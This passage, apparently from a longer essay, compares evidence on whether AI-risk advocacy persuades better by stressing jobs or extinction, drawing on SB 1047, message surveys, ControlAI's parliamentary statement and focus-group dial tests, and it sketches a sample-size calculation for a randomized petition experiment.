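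Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill was too mild, so politicians took it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry. He found this natural, since a bill that mostly required annual reports didn't look like an attempt to save everyone's lives. He acknowledges that the veto fits both views. Another researcher doubted that a tougher bill would have won anyone over, because the companies that lobbied against SB 1047 would have had even more reason to oppose it.

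Soares advises people to name the danger they actually believe in, which doesn't require rudeness or false certainty. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely shouldn't tell Denise that it "deserves attention even if the chance is tiny", because she hears that about many things and has learned to ignore it. But someone who does think the chance is small would have to say so, and Denise might ignore them too.

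The signatures of more than 100 British parliamentarians on ControlAI's statement are stronger evidence for Soares's side, because the statement uses the word "extinction" and they signed it publicly. However, nobody asked similar parliamentarians to sign a version without the word, which might have attracted more signatures or fewer.

Each side's evidence comes from a different audience doing a different thing.

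| Evidence | Audience | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | American adults online | Picked the most and least compelling messages |
| Soares | Prominent people he could reach | Praised a book, often in private |
| ControlAI | British parliamentarians, mostly after a briefing | Signed a public statement |

Both sides could therefore be right about their own audience. A message about jobs might work better on Denise, who has a few seconds and a nephew out of work, and one about extinction might work better on a parliamentarian who has set aside 45 minutes and can ask questions. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure whether support for rules about jobs leads to support for rules about loss of control, and ControlAI's signatures don't show what would make a million voters care.

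Even within one audience, whether a message seems to have worked can depend on which outcome is measured. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* describes an experiment in which 482 people read that unrestricted use of AI weakens pupils' mathematical reasoning and 511 didn't. Those who read it went from thinking that AI helps such skills to thinking that it harms them. Their demand for AI tools hardly changed, but they became more supportive of restrictions that would apply to everyone.

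The dial tests suggest that a speaker might not have to choose between the two subjects. The script Engagious recommends starts with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children. It then describes the break-in at Hugging Face, moves on to catastrophe, and finishes with specific rules. Conservatives in the groups disliked "more regulation" in general but grudgingly accepted these rules. Some conservative men worried that China wouldn't restrain itself if America did, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the rules but doubted that companies would obey them or that the government would enforce them well.

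This order makes sense because each part prepares listeners for a claim that is harder to believe. But Engagious didn't test the same material in a different order, so opening with the break-in or with extinction might have worked just as well.

An experiment could test the dispute more directly by randomly assigning people to an opening about jobs, an opening about extinction, or the combined script. Afterwards, everyone would get a chance to sign two real petitions, one for help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and one for limits on training superintelligence. If 5 percent of one group and 7 percent of another signed the second petition, researchers would need about this many people in each group to detect the difference reliably:

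$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.07 \times 0.93)}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}200$$

That makes about 6,600 people for the three openings, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. There aren't enough British parliamentarians for a test of that size, so a study of them could detect only much larger differences.
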